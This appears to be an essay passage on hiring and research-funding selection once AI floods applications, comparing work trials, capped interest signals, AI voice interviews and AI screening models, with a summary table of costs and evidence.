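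Newcomers have no track record, and employers may try too few of them. Suppose an established worker has an 80% chance of doing a job well and the average newcomer has a 70% chance, though for some newcomers it is 95%. An employer with one short job to fill does best by hiring the established worker. Trying newcomers would reveal the excellent ones, but other employers would get much of the benefit, so no single employer has enough reason to pay for the trials.

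In an experiment published in 2014, the economist Amanda Pallais hired inexperienced workers at random in an online marketplace and then published ratings of their work. Laschever and Weinstein (2021), in *Preference Signaling and Worker-Firm Matching*, cite the study as evidence that such information helps workers find jobs and raises total employment and output. This suggests that a platform could gain by subsidizing first jobs, especially now that a newcomer's cover letter is less persuasive.

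In a work trial, the applicant does the real job before the employer decides whom to hire. Schmidt and Hunter estimated a validity of 0.44 for job tryouts, but these typically lasted several months, longer than most applicants can leave another job. A three-day trial is more practical, but the employer learns less, and paying five finalists $300 a day each costs $4,500, not counting supervisors' time.

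A work trial can show how someone takes criticism and whether they check a model's work before passing it on, which a test rarely does. It can also help someone without a record. But unpaid trials favor people who can afford to work for nothing, and even paid ones exclude many who have a job or care for someone. A trial that people complete alone at home has the same weakness as any other take-home test.

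### Limits on applications

Polished applications used to show interest because each one took time to write. An organizer can restore that evidence by limiting how many times each applicant can express interest. If the limit is two, AI can't give an applicant a third signal, however many enthusiastic letters it writes.

In the academic job market for economists, candidates finishing a PhD between 2006 and 2008 applied to about 80 employers on average, so a department couldn't tell who would really come. The American Economic Association's *Signaling for Interviews in the Economics Job Market* explains that the association lets each candidate signal particular interest to at most two employers. Signals are free, but sending one to a department means not sending it to another.

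To measure the effect of a signal, the organizers asked candidates in 2007 and 2008 where they would have sent one more signal. Applications with a signal led to interviews at economics departments 31.5% of the time, compared with 24.7% for applications to the places candidates would have signaled next. The difference was about 21 percentage points at liberal arts colleges, which focus on teaching and may doubt that a researcher wants to work there. Signals seemed to help less at employers that received many of them.

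This was not an experiment, and candidates may simply have suited their first two choices better than their third. The signals also show interest rather than ability, but the system costs almost nothing to run.

Laschever and Weinstein studied a stronger version in a professional master's program at an American university. Firms invited some students to interviews but had to fill the remaining interview slots through an auction. Each student got the same number of points to bid, and the winners were guaranteed an interview. The data cover more than 400 applicants over five years.

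When less sought-after firms interviewed highly sought-after students, they were nearly twice as likely to hire those who had won the interview in the auction as those they had invited. Winning bids apparently helped these firms find strong candidates who would accept an offer. Students from outside the United States also made up a larger share of hires from the auction than of hires from invitations, perhaps because firms changed their minds about some students they had passed over once they had to meet them.

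These results come from one program whose students were already a selected group. A firm that recruits from the general public would need a job site or an industry association to hand out points and stop people from opening several accounts.

American universities get a similar signal when applicants apply early. Laschever and Weinstein cite research in which early applicants were more likely to be admitted, other things being equal, but note that early application also sorts applicants by financial need. A student who has to compare financial aid offers can't easily commit to one university, so early application favors richer families in a way that two free signals do not.

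Research funders have started to limit how many applications researchers can submit. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a cap in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. The NIH said there that relatively few lead researchers averaged more than six applications a year, but that AI tools had enabled some to submit more than 40. The limit is six per person per calendar year, with a few exceptions, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*.

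A cap of six applications per researcher stops someone from sending 40, but it doesn't prevent every researcher from sending two instead of one, which could matter more. The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its latest early-career grants, 60.4% more than the year before, and expects to fund about one in 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026).

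AI is only part of the reason for the increase in grant applications. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, is changing how it assesses grants partly in response to generative AI (UKRI, 2026). But *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) points out that tighter budgets also push researchers to apply for more of the grants that remain. A tighter cap on applications would reduce the assessment workload whatever the cause, but researchers with several good ideas would have to abandon some of them.

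A fee would also discourage mass applications. At $5 per application, ten applications would cost $50 and 500 would cost $2,500. However, $50 matters much more to an unemployed person than to a well-paid one. Employers could refund serious applicants, but applicants would have to trust them. Only half of the candidates in a Gartner survey trusted that the jobs they were applying for were legitimate. A fixed number of free signals avoids both problems.

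### Interviews led by AI

AI could also make it affordable to interview many more people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment covered about 70,000 applications from March to June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned some applicants to a human interviewer and others to an AI voice agent, and let a third group choose.

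The agent followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a standardized test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether to make an offer, regardless of whether the agent or a person had conducted the interview.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
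| Applicants who received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Interviews that covered enough topics and opened and closed naturally | 39% | 42% |
| Surveyed applicants who reported gender discrimination | 5.98% | 3.30% |
| Median time from interview to offer, for remote hires | 2.6 days | 6.7 days |
| Median time from first contact with the firm to starting work, for remote hires | 19 days | 22 days |

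Applicants interviewed by AI were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to last a month. This suggests that recruiters weren't just more lenient toward them, since leniency should have tended to produce worse hires. In the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

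They attribute the gain to consistency. Many human recruiters conducted the interviews, each slightly differently, which makes applicants harder to compare. The AI agent covered more topics on average and drew out more of the kinds of answers that predicted offers in human interviews.

The recruiters did not fully trust the AI interviews. After a human interview, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about a 10 percentage point higher chance of an offer, compared with about 7 points after an AI interview. Recruiters also gave more weight to the language test after AI interviews. This may have been a sensible precaution, or they may have ignored some useful information.

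The results are strong evidence for this kind of job, but a month's employment is a crude measure of performance. In its comparison of hiring studies, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) also warns that one provider, one labor market and one type of job limit how far the results apply. Jabarian, who accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study ended, says in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that the technology probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

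In another randomized experiment, with about 37,000 applicants, those who came through an AI-assisted interview passed the final round 20 percentage points more often than those who came through ordinary résumé screening. Some of the gain may have come from motivation, because an extra interview puts off people who don't much want the job.

The savings from AI interviews depend on local wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview cost about $2.48 in the Philippines and would cost $6.37 in a high-wage country, while an AI interview cost between $1.30 and $3.03. With a setup cost of $10,000, a firm in the Philippines would need about 8,500 interviews to break even at the lowest AI price and would never break even at the highest.

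The larger benefit may come from interviewing people who would otherwise get no interview. Suppose an employer has 141 applicants and its interviews have a validity of 0.42, the recent estimate for structured interviews. If it interviews ten applicants at random and hires the one who scores highest, the hire will perform on average about 0.65 standard deviations above the typical applicant. Interviewing all 141 raises this to about 1.1. But somebody still has to review the interviews, and in the experiment that took longer than before.

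AI interviews also disadvantage some applicants. About 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical problems. Using an AI interviewer doesn't by itself stop a candidate from reading out another model's answers.

In one experiment, 78% of applicants who could choose their interviewer picked AI. Those with lower test scores were more likely to pick it, so the choice itself became a signal. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model based on this experiment. In the model, once employers take the choice into account, weaker applicants end up worse off than if interviewers were assigned at random.

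### AI models that screen applications

Using AI to read applications is even cheaper, but a screening model may rate writing in its own style higher, as other AI judges do. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models write new opening summaries for 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the person's.

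On a bias scale where zero means no preference, five large models scored between 67% and 82% in favor of their own summaries, after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the text. Three models tended to choose their own summary even when human readers preferred the human-written one. In a simulated hiring process, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries.

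Models preferred their own writing to other models' less strongly and less consistently than they preferred it to human writing. GPT-4o, for example, preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Telling the screening model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias against human writing by 17% to 63%.

These models are now old, and they had only the summaries, without the applicant's work history. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test with newer models. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored the letters out of ten. When the evaluators had only the letter, the most favored writing model gained 0.45 points on average. When they also had the CV, the largest gain was 0.12 points.

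Small differences can still matter near a shortlist cutoff. In the worst case, the 25 stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. The difference in models pushed about two of the stronger candidates out of the top 25. Ordinary variation in the scores had about the same effect, since about two also dropped out when everyone used the same model.

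Pagan and colleagues worry that applicants without money will have to use small models. Many free chatbots run larger ones, so this may affect fewer people than they fear. The study used candidates who had not applied for the jobs, and it did not compare the models' judgments with those of human recruiters.

Its most useful finding may be that the evaluators rewarded letters for matching the wording of the job ad far more than for anything else. An employer who has learned to distrust tailored letters may therefore start rewarding them again if a model does the screening.

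Applicants may also refuse to accept a decision that no person made. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that AI rejected half of the applications for cybersecurity research funding before any human read them. After a backlash, the organizer, CRANE, agreed to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). Screening saves no time if people have to repeat it. If reviewers read a random sample of the rejected applications from the start, they could estimate how many good ones the model was missing.

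### How the methods compare

The costs below are rough. Those for AI interviews come from the experiment in the Philippines, and the amounts of staff time are assumptions.

| Method | What it reveals | Cost per candidate | Main weakness | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-person interview or supervised test | Unaided ability | 30 to 60 minutes of staff time for an interview, less for a group test | Travel, nerves and tasks unlike the job | Good for structured interviews, but mostly from before AI |
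| Oral exam or questions about submitted work | Understanding | 10 to 30 minutes | Inconsistent questions; penalizes poor speakers | Little on AI-assisted work |
| Drafts and version histories | How the work developed | A few minutes | Patient cheats can fake them | Little |
| Test that allows AI | Ability to direct and correct AI | An hour or more, plus frequent redesign | New models make it obsolete | No known estimate of validity |
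| Ratings and references | Whether past clients or managers were satisfied | Minutes | Excludes newcomers; referees are generous | Moderate, but old for references |
| Paid work trial | Performance on the real job | Several days' pay and supervision | Excludes people who can't take the time | Moderate for long trials, little for short ones |
| Limited signals or applications | Interest | Almost nothing | Needs an organizer; says little about ability | Moderate, from a few specialized markets |
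| AI-led interview | Answers to consistent questions | About $1.30 to $3.03, plus human review | Technical failures and hidden AI help | Strong, but mainly for entry-level service jobs |
| AI screening of written applications | Match between the text and the job ad | Probably a few cents at most | Rewards tailoring and familiar style | Good evidence of bias in tests, little from real hiring |
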